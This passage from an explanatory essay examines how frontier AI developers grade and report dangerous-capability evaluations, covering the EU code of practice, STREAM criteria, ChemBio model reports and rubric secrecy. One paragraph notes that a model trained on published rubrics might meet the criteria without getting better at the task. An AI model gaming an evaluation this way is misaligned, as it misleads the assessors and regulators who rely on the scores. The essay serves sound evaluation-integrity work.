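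The European Union's code of practice is a voluntary way for developers of the most capable models to comply with the AI Act. According to the text in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, developers who sign the code agree to send the EU's AI Office a report explaining how they scored their evaluations and how the scores compare with any human baselines. The report includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the office asks. When developers update the report, they add a log of what changed and why. This log covers the whole report, so a developer might not list every change to a rubric.

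Signatories must also define measurable levels of risk and allow a safety margin when they decide whether a model's risk is acceptable. The margin seems a good place for the caution that assessors might otherwise spread across dozens of grading decisions. But the code's deadline for a developer's risk framework depends on when the model goes on the market, not on when grading starts. A developer could therefore set a risk level after seeing some of the scores, unless its own rules prevent this.

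The European Commission's official text (2025) gives blinding graders and reporting how far they agree as two examples of how to avoid bias in human grading. A careful assessor needs both, because they address different problems. Two graders who know that a model comes from their employer could agree on every answer because they share a bias. Blinding would reduce that problem, while agreement figures would show whether the graders read the rubric in the same way.

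### How much developers report

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* checks three model reports from spring 2025 against STREAM. OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro were chosen because they were among the most detailed available. Of 23 criteria, 16 were at least partly met somewhere in these reports, but individual evaluations met far fewer. Anthropic's best-documented evaluation at least partly met 11 of 23 applicable criteria, and Google DeepMind's met 5 of 19. None of the reports stated concretely what evidence would have changed its conclusions.

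These figures show that the companies could have reported more without inventing new methods, because each report contained useful details that the others left out. STREAM didn't exist yet, so the companies weren't ignoring it. The figures are old, and the researchers' impression is that reports have become more detailed over time.

The report should include the scoring rule, as results from the Virology Capabilities Test show. OpenAI tested o1 and o3 on an early version with one correct option per question, and both scored 59%. When SecureBio used its recommended format, in which a model has to select every correct statement, o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%. A reader who saw only the first result would have thought that the newer model, o3, had not improved on o1.

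Even checking a report against STREAM involves grading. For most evaluations, two researchers independently judged every criterion. They then discussed their disagreements with a third and settled the few that remained by majority vote. They also invited the companies to challenge the results.

### Expert time, secret rubrics and unexpected answers

Experts are scarce and expensive, which is the most practical objection to these steps, but fixing the rules, hiding names and keeping a log take little of their time. In the example with 200 runs, marking every answer once and 50 of them twice would take 125 hours at half an hour per answer, or a little over a week for three experts. The EU code suggests that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, including design and analysis.

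Trying out the rubrics could take much longer. Twenty trial answers for each of 50 tasks would take 500 hours at the same rate. Assessors could reuse the rubrics for later models to spread this time over several assessments, or try fewer answers and accept that they will miss more gaps. If experts don't have time to mark all the final answers either, they can mark a random sample and use it to correct the autograder's score.

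A second objection is that developers could train their models on published rubrics, and a model might learn to meet the criteria without getting better at the work. This is a good reason not to publish every rubric, but it doesn't apply to the grading procedure, the log or the scores under different rules. Once the assessors have stopped using a task, they can describe a change to its rubric in general terms, such as "we no longer give credit for buffers that inhibit the enzyme".

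SecureBio reports only overall statistics so that developers can't optimize for particular tasks. It also forbids them to train on its tests and publishes corrections when it finds errors. Canadian government guidance, ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, also supports withholding details that could enable misuse or make a test less valid. But readers then can't check individual marks. STREAM's solution is to show sensitive material to an independent party, who then vouches for it publicly. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, similarly separates what developers can publish from what they should share only with trusted organizations or keep private.

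An outside checker needs to see enough answers to catch grading errors. If 10% of an evaluation's marks are wrong, five randomly chosen answers will include no wrong marks 59% of the time, while 50 will almost always include at least one. The five samples that signatories of the EU code must provide are useful for understanding a test, but the AI Office would have to ask for many more to check the grading.

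No rubric can anticipate every good answer, but the assessors can decide in advance who will judge an unexpected one. They could give it to two experts who don't know which model wrote it and ask whether it would achieve the task's goal. If the experts accept it, the assessors add the new method to the rubric and regrade all models' answers to that task. They could also set a limit on unexpected answers in advance, such as 10% of all answers. Above that limit, they would treat the rubric as unfinished and postpone any conclusion until they had revised it and tested it on fresh answers.
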